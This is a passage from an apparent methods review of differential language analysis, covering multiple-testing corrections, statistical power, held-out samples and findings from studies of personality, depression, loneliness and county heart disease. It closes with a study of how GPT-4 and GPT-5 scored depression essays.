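Language features are probably less strongly correlated with each other than those biological measurements. In *Seeing the “Big” Picture*, Carpenter, Crutchley and colleagues (2016) examined 200 topics in text from users of Happify, a well-being app. Most of the 19,900 pairs of topics were weakly correlated or uncorrelated, while 41 were moderately correlated and 6 strongly. Overlapping phrases are likely to be more strongly correlated than topics.

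Kanduri and colleagues suggest a check that works well for DLA. The researcher shuffles the scores among the essays, reruns the whole analysis, counts the significant words and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any link between words and scores but keeps the correlations among the words. If the real analysis gives 30 significant words and 4% of the shuffled runs give at least 30, the length of the list is only modest evidence that the scores are related to the language at all. They recommend Benjamini-Yekutieli as a compromise for highly correlated data, since it made large batches of false findings rarer and smaller while losing fewer real effects than Bonferroni.

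### Missed words and trivial ones

Every correction that removes false findings also removes some real ones, because it lowers each test's power, which is the probability of detecting a relation of a given size. With 955 essays, a word tested alone needs a correlation of about 0.06 to pass, but a word tested as one of 1,000 needs 0.13 under Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is usually between the two. If 100 of the 1,000 words pass, for example, the limit is a p-value of 0.005, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

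The next table gives approximate figures for 955 essays. The "average estimate" is the average correlation the researcher would report when the word passes.

| True correlation | Chance of passing, only word tested | Average estimate if it passes | Chance of passing, one of 1,000 with Bonferroni | Average estimate if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.09 | 0.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 87% | 0.11 | 17% | 0.15 |
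| 0.15 | over 99% | 0.15 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | over 99% | 0.20 | 99% | 0.20 |

A Bonferroni correction would therefore miss a word with a true correlation of 0.10 five times out of six. If 50 words each had a true correlation of that size, the list would contain about eight of them, and a second study of another 955 essays would also find about eight, most of them different. The two lists could look contradictory even though the model had not changed.

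Rare words are especially easy to miss. Suppose a phrase occurs in 10 of the 955 essays, and the scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. For the phrase to reach a correlation of 0.13, those ten essays would need to score nearly 8 points higher on average than the others. A word that occurs in half the essays would need a difference of only about 1.6 points. A plain statement of a wish to die may well raise a score by 8 points, but the analysis would usually miss a rare phrase that raises it by 5.

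Schwartz and colleagues counted how many of 24,530 words and phrases were significantly related to gender in random subsets of their volunteers. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction because they considered Bonferroni overly strict. The table shows how power grows with sample size, listing these counts beside the correlations that each sample size can detect. Those correlations, in the middle columns, come from the standard formula with a significance threshold of 0.05 before correction.

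| People | Smallest significant correlation, one test | Smallest significant correlation, Bonferroni for 24,530 tests | Words and phrases significantly related to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.088 | 0.21 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.067 | 1,489 |
| 50,000 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 13,152 |

Schwartz and colleagues ran this analysis because earlier studies disagreed. Huffaker and Calvert had found that males used more emoticons in a sample of 100 teenage bloggers, while several other studies, and Schwartz and colleagues' own, found that females did. The bloggers may really have differed from the people in the other studies, but Schwartz and colleagues conclude that samples of 50 or 500 are too small for testing individual words. By that standard, 955 essays are not many, but some words may correlate much more strongly with a model's scores than with personality, which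 would make them easier to detect.

At the other end of the table, more than half of the words and phrases are significantly related to gender. With 50,000 people, a correlation of 0.021 is significant even after Bonferroni correction, although it accounts for less than 0.05% of the variation. Carpenter and colleagues say of their 152,747 app users that at this size "nearly everything is significant". In a smaller group of 10,818 users who had written at least 500 words each, 14 of the 200 topics were significantly correlated with improving well-being after correction, but only weakly.

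Samples of this size are easy to obtain when a model supplies the outcome, because scoring another 50,000 texts takes only computing time. A researcher with that many texts should decide in advance how small a correlation is worth reporting.

### Why the strongest correlations are too high

The correlation in a sample differs from the true correlation by chance. A researcher who reports only the words that pass a strict limit selects for words whose correlations were exaggerated by chance. In the table for 955 essays, a word with a true correlation of 0.10 that passes under Bonferroni has an average estimate of 0.15. A word with a true correlation of 0.05 rarely passes, but when it does, its estimate is nearly three times the true value.

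Correcting for multiple tests increases the exaggeration. If the word with a true correlation of 0.10 is the only one tested, its significant estimates average only 0.11, because it doesn't need an unusually high estimate to pass the significance limit. A strict correction protects against false findings but exaggerates weak, real correlations more. The exaggeration disappears once the true correlation is well above the limit.

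Ranking has the same effect even without a limit. The strongest of 1,000 unrelated words would have a correlation of about 0.11 in a sample of 955 essays, and about 0.33 in a sample of 100. Unless the sample is very large, the sizes of the largest words in a word cloud are therefore the least reliable. Schwartz and colleagues, comparing their results with older studies, note that effect sizes tend to become smaller and more stable as samples grow.

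A second study is the simplest way to get an unbiased estimate. Most of the correlations at the top of the first list are likely to shrink, so the second study needs a larger sample than those correlations suggest. If the first study gives 0.15 and the true value is 0.10, a follow-up just large enough to detect 0.15 will often fail, and its author may wrongly conclude that the word was a false finding.

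### Short texts and rare words

In a short text, chance also affects how often a word appears. Someone who uses "tired" once per hundred words on average will not use it in 37% of their 100-word essays, and will use it three times or more in 8% of them. This noise weakens correlations between word use and people's characteristics. Suppose people's long-run rates of using a word average 1%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and correlate at 0.30 with their self-report scores. The expected correlation is about 0.25 with 1,000-word texts but only 0.13 with 100-word texts. This is why studies set minimum lengths, such as Schwartz and colleagues' 1,000 words per person.

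Model scores differ from self-report scores because the model receives only the essay. If the essay contains "tired" twice, the model received exactly two uses of the word, whatever the writer's long-run habits. Short texts are therefore less of a handicap when the outcome is a model score. Comparing the words that correlate with each kind of score can be misleading, because noise from short texts weakens only the self-report correlations.

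Rare words remain a problem for both outcomes, because their correlations rest on a handful of essays. The problem is clearest in comparisons of two groups of texts. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, looked for words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's relative frequencies from the other's, common words such as "to" and "the" dominated the list. When they compared ratios instead, rare words did. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

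Removing words below some minimum frequency does not solve this, because the words just above the minimum then become the most extreme. Monroe and colleagues cite a published list of the baby names most typical of educated parents, which included only names used at least ten times. The top names, such as Lucienne and Dov, were probably used little more than ten times. Removing common words can discard useful ones. A standard list of words to ignore includes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and "not" and "I", which may matter in an essay about mood.

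Their solution starts from the log-odds ratio, which is the logarithm of a word's odds in one group divided by its odds in the other. It is 0 if both groups use the word equally often. Before calculating it, they add some imaginary uses of every word to both groups, in proportion to how common the word is in general. This addition is called a prior. They then divide the result by its standard error:

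δ = log [ (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a) ] − log [ (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a) ]

z ≈ δ / √( 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a) )

Here y₁ and y₂ are the number of times the word appears in each group, n₁ and n₂ are the total number of words in each group, a is the number of imaginary uses of the word, and A is the total number of imaginary words. Suppose the essays that a model scored high total 50,000 words, the essays it scored low also total 50,000 words, and the prior adds 10,000 imaginary words to each group.

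| | "numb" | "tired" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in high-scoring essays | 4 | 150 |
| Uses in low-scoring essays | 0 | 75 |
| Log-odds ratio without the prior | infinite | 0.69 |
| Imaginary uses added to each group | 0.5 | 20 |
| Log-odds ratio with the prior (δ) | 2.20 | 0.58 |
| Standard error | 1.49 | 0.13 |
| z | 1.5 | 4.6 |

Without the prior, "numb" has an infinite ratio from only four uses and ranks above "tired". The prior makes that ratio finite, and dividing by the standard error then puts "tired" well ahead. "Numb" may still be a cue, but four uses are too few to tell.

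The analyst chooses the size of the prior. With 100,000 imaginary words instead of 10,000, the z for "tired" would fall to about 3.0. When Monroe and colleagues added 500 imaginary words per party for each day of Senate speeches, "the", "of" and "not" dropped out of their list of the 20 most Republican words, and "infant", "alive" and "brutal" entered it.

The method is more useful as a check on DLA of model scores than as a replacement for it. It requires the researcher to divide the essays into groups, which discards information about the scores. A z above 1.96 corresponds to an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, so the researcher still has to correct for the number of words tested. The standard error also depends only on total counts, so 30 uses of "numb" by one writer have the same weight as one use by each of 30 writers. DLA's separate regressions avoid this mistake because they treat each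 author as one observation.

### Choosing words and testing them on the same essays

Combining 20 promising words into an index and correlating it with the model's scores in the essays used to find them greatly exaggerates how well the words together account for the scores. If all 1,000 candidate words are unrelated to the scores and to each other, the best 20 in 955 essays will have correlations of around 0.09 each, positive or negative. An index that adds up these words, with the signs reversed for the negative ones, will correlate with the scores at about 0.39 in those essays, but its expected correlation in new essays is zero.

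An ordinary significance test of this index would give a tiny p-value, because the test assumes that the researcher chose the words before looking at the scores. The same problem arises less visibly when a researcher tries several numbers of topics, cutoffs for rare words and sets of covariates, then keeps the combination with the most interesting list. This also uses the scores to choose what to test.

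The remedy is a held-out sample, a set of essays not used in any of these choices. With 955 essays, the researcher could choose 20 words using one half and test only those words in the other. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, a word then needs a correlation of about 0.14, only slightly more than the 0.13 needed when testing 1,000 words in the full set. Selection also doesn't exaggerate the estimates for the 20 words, provided the researcher reports all 20 and not just those that pass the second test. The main drawback is that a shortlist chosen from half the essays is less reliable.

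To evaluate predictions, Schwartz and colleagues randomly set aside 25% of their volunteers, ran DLA on the rest, and built predictive models from only the features it selected. On the held-out volunteers, these models were about as accurate as models that used every feature. This is good evidence that the selected features, taken together, carry information about new people, but it does not confirm any individual word.

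A psychologist who needs another 500 questionnaire scores has to recruit 500 people, but a researcher who needs another 500 scores from a language model only has to find more essays and run the model on them. Researchers who study language models therefore have little excuse for testing a word only on the essays that suggested it.

### Several texts by one author, several scores for one text

All of these calculations assume independent observations, which several texts by one author are not. They share a vocabulary and often a level of distress, so each additional text adds less information than a text by someone new. For authors with m texts each, a rough formula for the equivalent number of independent texts is

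effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ_word × ρ_score)

Here ρ_word is the correlation between two texts by the same author in how often they contain the word, and ρ_score is the same correlation for their scores. With 100 authors, ten texts each, ρ_word = 0.5 and ρ_score = 0.6, the 1,000 texts give about as much information as 270 independent texts. A correlation then needs to be about 0.12 to be significant in a single test, but treating the texts as independent lowers that threshold to 0.06. Corrections for multiple testing do not help, because the p-values they use are already too small.

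One solution is to pool each person's texts, as Carpenter and colleagues did with everything each user had written on the app. They also reduced each user's repeated questionnaire scores to one number, the slope of well-being over time. Pooling is simple and safe, but it discards any differences among one person's texts.

A multilevel model keeps those differences by estimating two relations at once. For words, the between-person relation would show whether people who write "tired" more often get higher scores than other people. The within-person relation would show whether a person's texts get higher scores when they contain "tired" more often than is usual for that person. Carpenter and colleagues separated the two relations for app use and estimated that a user's positive emotion was 1.26 points higher on a 100-point scale after two weeks of daily use than after a period without any.

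For questions about a model, the within-person relation is often more interesting. It holds constant whatever does not change about the writer, such as age, dialect and general style, so these cannot explain why one text scored higher than another. It still does not isolate the word's effect, because a text that mentions tiredness more often may also describe a worse week.

Repeated scores of the same text are the extreme case of non-independent observations. If a model scores each of 955 essays ten times, a program that treats the results as 9,550 independent observations will report correlations as low as 0.02 as significant in a single test, when the correct threshold is still 0.06. Averaging the ten scores avoids this error and removes most of the randomness in the model's scores, but the gain is usually small. If that randomness accounts for 10% of the variation in single scores, averaging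 raises a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.21. The same computation would be better used to score essays by new people.

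## What the method found in studies of people

Schwartz and colleagues studied 15.4 million Facebook messages from about 75,000 volunteers, who were 23 years old on average and 62% female. The volunteers had also filled in a questionnaire on five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism. People high in neuroticism tend to be anxious and low in mood, and people low in it are called emotionally stable. With so many volunteers, chance is unlikely to explain the study's main results. It found thousands of words significantly related to conscientiousness, while the earlier study that linked "hug" to agreeableness covered 406 bloggers and found only 13.

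### Personality on Facebook

Volunteers high in neuroticism wrote "hate", "depressed" and "sick of" more than others of the same age and gender. These results mainly confirm that the method works, since someone who reports low mood on a questionnaire can be expected to write about it. The words associated with emotional stability were less predictable and included "blessed", "sports", "vacation", "beach", "church" and "team". The researchers suggested that an active life may make people more emotionally stable.

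Schwartz and colleagues had to look at the messages again to interpret some results. "My wife" and "my girlfriend" were among the most typical phrases for men, while the typical words for women were "husband" and "boyfriend", without "my". Men did write "my" before these words more often, but women also wrote "her husband", "amazing husband" and many other combinations. The researchers concluded that the difference arises at least partly because men seldom write about other people's partners, so it does not necessarily show that men are more possessive.

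The predictions of gender were 91.9% accurate, compared with about 62% for guessing "female" every time. For the other outcomes, the table gives the correlations between predicted and actual values for the held-out volunteers.

| Outcome | LIWC categories | Words, phrases and topics | Variation accounted for by words, phrases and topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.65 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 18% |
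| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 12% |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 | 10% |

The open vocabulary did better every time, and adding the LIWC categories to it did not improve the results. Even with thousands of words per person, the best model explained only about 10% of the variation in neuroticism. Other researchers have done better with Facebook posts. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* lists correlations of 0.30 to 0.46 for personality in a study of 4,824 people, and 0.54 to 0.63 in another of 1,943.

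### Depression in medical records

In the personality study, participants wrote the posts and also answered the questionnaire. Someone who likes to complain may do so in both, which would produce a correlation even if the trait had nothing to do with it. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* by taking the outcome from hospital files.

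The researchers approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of a large city hospital. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their records and social media, and 1,175 could log in to Facebook. Of those, 114 had a diagnosis of depression in their records and had written at least 500 words of Facebook posts before it. The researchers matched each of the 114 with five patients who had no such diagnosis, and used only posts from before the depressed patient's first diagnosis. After one exclusion, the sample was 683 people.

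A model using words, phrases and topics reached an AUC of 0.69, meaning it ranked a random depressed patient above a random non-depressed one 69% of the time. Age, gender and race alone gave 0.57. If the model's scores followed a bell curve of the same width in each group, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 20% of the patients without depression would catch about 44% of those with it. It would flag about 165 of the 683 patients, of whom about 51 would have the diagnosis.

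Posts from the last six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, and posts from three to nine months before gave 0.62. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.04, because they come from only 307 patients, 56 of them depressed. The lower AUC for the earlier posts is consistent with the posts reflecting a developing depression.

Eichstaedt and colleagues say that the model is about as accurate as screening questionnaires. They take the questionnaires' accuracy from another study, which checked them against insurance claims for 1,551 elderly adults. Claims and hospital codes are imperfect evidence of depression, since a code may record only that a patient mentioned having had it. Even a good questionnaire will disagree with poor records, so the comparison does not establish that Facebook posts could replace questionnaires.

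DLA on the same posts tested 200 topics, and 7 were significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. One topic, which included the words "tears", "cry" and "pain", had a standardised coefficient (β) of 0.15, and another, which included "hate" and "ugh", had 0.12. Among the LIWC lists, the one with "I", "me" and "my" had the strongest association, at 0.19. Psychologists often interpret the use of these pronouns as a sign of self-preoccupation, and a meta-analysis that the researchers cite found an average correlation of 0.13 with depression.

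The strongest topic, at 0.20, was "hospital, pain, surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that people with depression visit emergency departments more often than others. Frequent hospital visits for any reason may also give doctors more chances to record depression that would otherwise go unnoticed. The topic may therefore be associated partly with being diagnosed, and not only with having depression.

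Facebook posts also help predict illnesses that have little to do with mood. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* covers 999 patients and 21 groups of diseases. It reports that adding Facebook language to demographic data improved predictions for 18 of the 21 groups and was particularly effective for diabetes, as well as for anxiety, depression and psychosis.

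### Loneliness and depression share most of their words

A word that correlates with depression may also correlate with many related conditions. Liu, Ungar and colleagues (2022) examined one of these, loneliness, in *Head versus heart*. They used 3.4 million Facebook posts from 2,986 American adults who had filled in the PHQ-9 and answered three questions about how often they lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated. The depression and loneliness scores correlated at 0.55.

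Of the language features that correlated significantly with loneliness, 27 of the 31 LIWC categories, 75% of the topics and 52% of the words and phrases also correlated with depression. Some overlap is inevitable because loneliness and depression scores correlate at 0.55. A word that correlates at 0.16 with depression and has no link of its own to loneliness will still correlate at about 0.09 with loneliness (0.16 × 0.55). Many of the correlations with loneliness were about that size, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with the depression score as a covariate, alongside age and gender.

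| LIWC category | Correlation with loneliness | With depression held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "We", "our", "us" | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Affiliation ("friends", "love") | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Differentiation ("but", "not", "if") | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| "I", "me", "my" | 0.10 | not significant |
| Sadness | 0.09 | not significant |
| Anger | 0.09 | not significant |

After adjusting for depression, the words for sadness, anger and the self no longer stood out, while those for relationships did. A psychologist who had measured only loneliness would probably have reported all six rows as the language of loneliness. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say what the adjusted figures measure once everything that loneliness shares with depression has been removed.

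The same caution applies to a language model's depression score. Someone who has only that score cannot tell whether a word that correlates with it is a cue to depression or to loneliness.

### Happiness, meaning and psychological richness

Conversely, one topic can correlate in different directions with two outcomes that both sound desirable. In *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text*, Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 2,644 Americans working full-time to rate their lives with 15 adjectives such as "happy", "purposeful" and "interesting". The ratings gave scores for happiness, meaning and psychological richness, which is the sense of having had a varied and interesting life.

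A topic containing "political, society, human" correlated at −0.09 with happiness and 0.12 with richness, and one containing "health, mental, problem" correlated at −0.15 and 0.09. People who post about politics or mental illness tend to describe their lives as less happy but more interesting. Whether these topics indicate low well-being therefore depends on whether well-being is defined as happiness or richness.

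A theme label can hide similar differences between topics. Bonner and colleagues sorted the topics into themes by hand, and "God and Religion" included topics that correlated with happiness in opposite directions. The correlation was 0.10 for "church, sunday, pastor" and −0.13 for "god, us, faith, trust, plan". The first topic may reflect going to church with other people and the second may reflect turning to religion in a difficult time, but the correlations cannot confirm that.

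The reported topic correlations ranged from 0.057 to 0.21 in absolute value. The largest was for a topic beginning "wrong, stupid, dumb", which went with lower happiness and on its own accounts for about 4% of the variation in happiness. Age, gender, income and education predicted happiness at 0.23, and adding all the language raised this to 0.25. For meaning, the figure rose from 0.26 to 0.29. Neither improvement was significant. Language made a significant difference only for richness, where the figure rose from 0.13 to 0.21.

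These results also qualify the 2013 finding that an open vocabulary predicts better than LIWC. The table compares LIWC with the 2,000 Facebook topics in all three studies.

| Outcome | People | LIWC | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism (Schwartz and colleagues) | 71,968 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Depression (Liu and colleagues) | 2,986 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Loneliness (Liu and colleagues) | 2,986 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
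| Happiness (Bonner and colleagues) | 2,644 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Meaning (Bonner and colleagues) | 2,644 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Psychological richness (Bonner and colleagues) | 2,644 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With fewer than 3,000 people, about 70 word lists did as well as or better than 2,000 topics in most cases, probably because a model cannot reliably estimate 2,000 weights from so few people. The two smaller studies both began with 3,215 people from the same survey company and appear to use the same survey. Many of the same people are probably in both, so the studies are not independent evidence.

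### The dispute over Twitter and heart disease

DLA can also compare places. *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) used 148 million tweets from 2009 and 2010 to compare the language of 1,347 American counties with their death rates from the most common form of heart disease. Angry words correlated with the death rate at 0.17 and words for positive emotions at −0.11. Topics full of swearing and hostility correlated at 0.18 to 0.27, and topics about skilled jobs, such as "service, skills, conference", at −0.14 to −0.17.

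A model using only tweets predicted heart disease death rates in counties it had not been trained on, with a correlation of 0.42 between predicted and actual rates. A model using ten standard risk factors, including smoking, obesity, diabetes, income and education, reached 0.36. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.049), but it was surprising that tweets did even as well as smoking and diabetes rates. The typical Twitter user was about 31, far younger than most people who die of heart disease. Eichstaedt and colleagues wrote that "the people tweeting are not the people dying", and suggested that young people's tweets reflect conditions shared by everyone in the county.

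Unexpectedly, counties that used more words from a list for positive relationships had slightly more deaths, with a correlation of 0.08. "Love" made up more than a third of the uses of listed words, and in a sample of tweets it mostly referred to loving things rather than people. Without "love", the correlation fell to 0.02 and was no longer significant. The explanation is convincing, and the researchers reported it openly. But they looked for it because the result surprised them, and researchers are less likely to check for a misleading word when it supports the result they expect.

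Brown and Coyne (2018) raised a more fundamental objection in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?* They reran the analysis on the same data, with deaths by suicide in place of deaths from heart disease. The associations reversed, and counties with more negative language had fewer suicides. If hostile tweets were a sign of poor psychological health in a community, one would expect suicide to be among the first causes of death to rise with them.

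The original team replicated the result on new data, and Twitter language again predicted deaths from heart disease. This makes it unlikely that the first result was an accident of one set of tweets. It is a weaker answer to Brown and Coyne. If angry tweets are simply more common in places where heart disease is common and suicide is not, the correlation would appear in new data too, because counties change slowly. The dispute seems to have weakened the psychological explanation more than the prediction. A defender of that explanation could argue that anger damages the heart in particular and that suicide has other causes, such as isolation or access to guns, but the county data cannot show whether this is true.

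### Carrying a word list to a new population

Most of these samples were American, and most of the people in them were women. Researchers have to test whether the same words go with the same outcomes in other groups. Rai and colleagues (2024) did this for depression among Black and White Americans. According to De Freitas's (2024) summary in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, they could predict depression from White people's Facebook posts but not from Black people's. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* adds that using "I" on social media was associated with depression only among the White participants.

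A difference of this kind is easy to claim by mistake. If a word correlates with depression at 0.15 in one group of 400 people and at 0.05 in another, the first correlation is significant and the second is not, but the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.16. Establishing a difference requires testing directly whether race changes the relation between the word and depression.

Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in the language of Black people. De Freitas disputes this reading because Facebook is public and many people hide their feelings there. People who face prejudice have more reason to discuss mental illness only in private.

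The hospital study makes both accounts harder to accept in full. Its posts also came from Facebook, and 70% of its patients were Black, yet "I", "me" and "my" were among its strongest markers of depression, at 0.19. If these words had no relation to depression among the Black patients, and variation was similar in both groups, the coefficient among the other 30% would have to be about 0.63 (0.19 / 0.30), almost five times the average in the meta-analysis. The two studies' results may differ because the hospital study used recorded diagnoses rather than symptom severity, or because of the kind of people who come to an emergency department. The hospital team controlled for race but did not report results for each group separately, so the question remains open.

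Some people are also more likely than others to write anything at all. In *What else are you worried about?*, Rohrer, Brümmer and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 35,000 answers to that optional question in a German household survey, using a version of DLA that recorded only whether each word occurred. For each additional point of life satisfaction on an 11-point scale, the odds that a person answered were 15% lower, and people with the highest school qualification had more than twice the odds of those with the lowest. The words in these answers therefore describe the worries of relatively dissatisfied and well-educated people. The topics also changed over time, with worries about war and terrorism peaking in 2003, when the Iraq war began, and worries about rising prices in 2008.

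Before using a word list in a new setting, a clinic should therefore retest the words on texts and outcomes collected there. If a language model supplies the score, the clinic should also test whether the score is equally accurate for each group. A model that treats "I" as a sign of depression in every essay would give misleading scores to people whose use of the word is unrelated to depression, even if the same words correlated with its scores in every group.

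### Why people use the words

Some associations are consistent enough to be reliable descriptions, although none of the studies explains them. Hostile language correlates with neuroticism, diagnosed depression, loneliness and unhappiness, in samples ranging from young Facebook users to hospital patients. Words for shared activities and relationships tend to correlate negatively with these outcomes.

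Emotionally stable people wrote "sports" and "team" more often. Playing in a team may make people more stable, as Schwartz and colleagues suggested. Stable people may also find it easier to join a team and stay in it, or good health and a decent income may make both more likely. Anxious people may even play just as much sport but post about it less. Each explanation predicts the same positive correlation, so a larger sample would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

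Liu and colleagues found that lonely people wrote more about reading and writing. They state that their study is correlational and cannot establish causes, yet they propose that training against loneliness might include "reducing self-directed activities like reading and writing". If people read because they are lonely, and reading gives them some comfort, this would make matters worse. Testing the proposal would take an experiment in which some people changed their habits and others did not.

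## The study of GPT-4's depression scores

A language model's score should be easier to explain than a person's choice of words, because the model is given only the text. Explaining why lonely people write more about reading, for example, would take an experiment on people's lives. In a study published in 2024 and revised in October 2025, Ganesan and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to explain a model's scores with DLA. They had GPT-4 score 955 essays for depression, looked for words associated with a high total score, and concluded that GPT-4 relies mainly on the passages it cites as evidence.

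### The essays

*Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* describes the online survey from August 2020 that produced the essays. The researchers recruited about half of the participants because they had reported a diagnosis of major depression or generalised anxiety, and recruited the rest without screening. After exclusions, 963 people remained, 679 from the United Kingdom and 284 from the United States. Seven of the 963 left the depression essay blank. The average self-report score on the PHQ-9 was 11.6, which is in the moderate range, and the standard deviation was 7.6.

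Recruiting so many people with a diagnosis spreads out the self-report scores, which raises every correlation with them. GPT-4's totals correlated with these scores at 0.71. In a group whose self-report scores had a standard deviation of 5, a model with errors as large as GPT-4's would reach only about 0.55.

Participants wrote their essays before they filled in the questionnaire, so they did not copy its vocabulary. But many could answer yes or no in the words of the essay question, which began "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" Participants who had been depressed were asked to write more about that, and those who had not were asked to write more about not being depressed. The amount they wrote about their symptoms was supposed to reflect how depressed they were. Participants took a median of four minutes to write both this essay and a similar one about worry.

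### The prompt and one scored essay

GPT-4 received each essay with a set of instructions but without the question the writer had answered, which may have reduced its accuracy somewhat. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress from 1,437 people's spoken accounts. When they added a description of the study to the prompt for one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, the correlation between its direct estimates and self-report rose from 0.443 to 0.470.

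The instructions for the depression essays listed the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, mostly in the questionnaire's own words, and set out three steps:

1. Find the symptoms that the essay clearly states, quote the relevant passages and score each symptom from 0 to 3.
2. Estimate a score for every remaining symptom, taking into account the severity of those already found.
3. Add up the nine scores and name a category from "None" to "Severe".

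The instructions defined 0 as a symptom the writer did not experience and 3 as high severity. The PHQ-9 instead measures how often a symptom has bothered the person. Someone who slept slightly badly every night would score 3 on the questionnaire, but a model following these instructions could reasonably return 1.

Ganesan and colleagues published one essay together with GPT-4's reply. The writer feels overwhelmed by domestic and financial responsibilities, resents the lack of help and avoids talking to people. GPT-4 scored the essay as follows.

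| Symptom | Score | Basis given by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 2 | Cites "I feel overwhelmed" |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 2 | Cites "annoyed with myself for allowing it to continue" |
| Trouble concentrating | 0 | Cites "my emotions are unpredictable" |
| Loss of interest | 1 | Inferred from a tone of hopelessness and resentment |
| Sleep problems | 1 | Inferred, because stress may affect sleep |
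| Tiredness | 1 | Inferred, because feeling overwhelmed could imply mental fatigue |
| Changes in appetite | 1 | Inferred, because stress often affects eating |
| Slowness or restlessness | 1 | Inferred from "avoiding talking to people" |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0 | No mention in the essay |

The total is 9, with 4 points from cited symptoms and 5 from inferred ones. Nothing the writer said about food supports the point for appetite. GPT-4 also labelled the essay "Moderate", although a PHQ-9 total of 9 is mild. The instructions named the categories but gave no cutoffs, so the total is a safer outcome to analyse than the category.

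### Agreement with experts and with the writers

Two psychologists who co-authored the study scored 209 randomly selected essays using a procedure similar to GPT-4's. For those essays, the table gives correlations for the total score and for five of the nine symptoms.

| | GPT-4 and experts | GPT-4 and self-report | Experts and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Low mood | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
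| Sleep problems | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The two experts' totals correlated at 0.83, so GPT-4 agreed with each expert almost as well as they agreed with each other. It also matched the writers' own scores about as well as the experts did. This is a good result for a general-purpose model that was not trained on these essays. A smaller language model trained on the essays and their PHQ-9 scores reached 0.69, and the questionnaire's reliability in this survey was about 0.79.

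GPT-4 and the experts worked from the same essays under similar instructions, so they missed the same things, and their higher agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. If a writer had trouble sleeping and left it out, both could only guess. The clearest case is suicidal thoughts, where GPT-4 and the experts agreed fairly well about what the essays implied, but neither came close to what the writers reported on the questionnaire. Most of that gap probably comes from what people left out of their essays, which better judgement could not recover.

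These correlations also don't show whether the scores are at the right level. A model that scored everyone five points too low would have the same correlation as one that got the level right. For example, when Kaliosis and colleagues told Llama 3.1 how scores were distributed, its average error fell from 11.0 points to 7.8, but its correlation with self-report rose only from 0.443 to 0.452.

Good agreement also doesn't explain how GPT-4 arrived at its scores. A model that looked only for "depressed" and "not depressed" might agree quite well with an expert who considered the whole essay, because most people who call themselves depressed also have high scores. To find out what GPT-4 used from the essays, Ganesan and colleagues examined the passages it cited.

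### Cited and inferred symptoms

On average, GPT-4 cited evidence for 26% of the nine symptoms and inferred the other 74%. Across 955 essays, that makes about 2,200 cited scores and 6,400 inferred ones. Ganesan and colleagues later gave GPT-5 the same task, and it cited evidence for 24% of the symptoms. The next table shows how well each model's cited and inferred scores correlated with self-report.

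| Symptom | GPT-4: essays with a citation | Cited | Inferred | GPT-5: essays with a citation | Cited | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 96% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 89% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Loss of interest | 54% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Tiredness | 25% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 17% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 24% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Sleep problems | 11% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 12% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
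| Trouble concentrating | 9% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 12% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 6% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 13% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Changes in appetite | 5% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 6% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 3% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Nearly two thirds of GPT-4's citations were for low mood or loss of interest, so any analysis of the cited words is mostly about how people describe those two symptoms.

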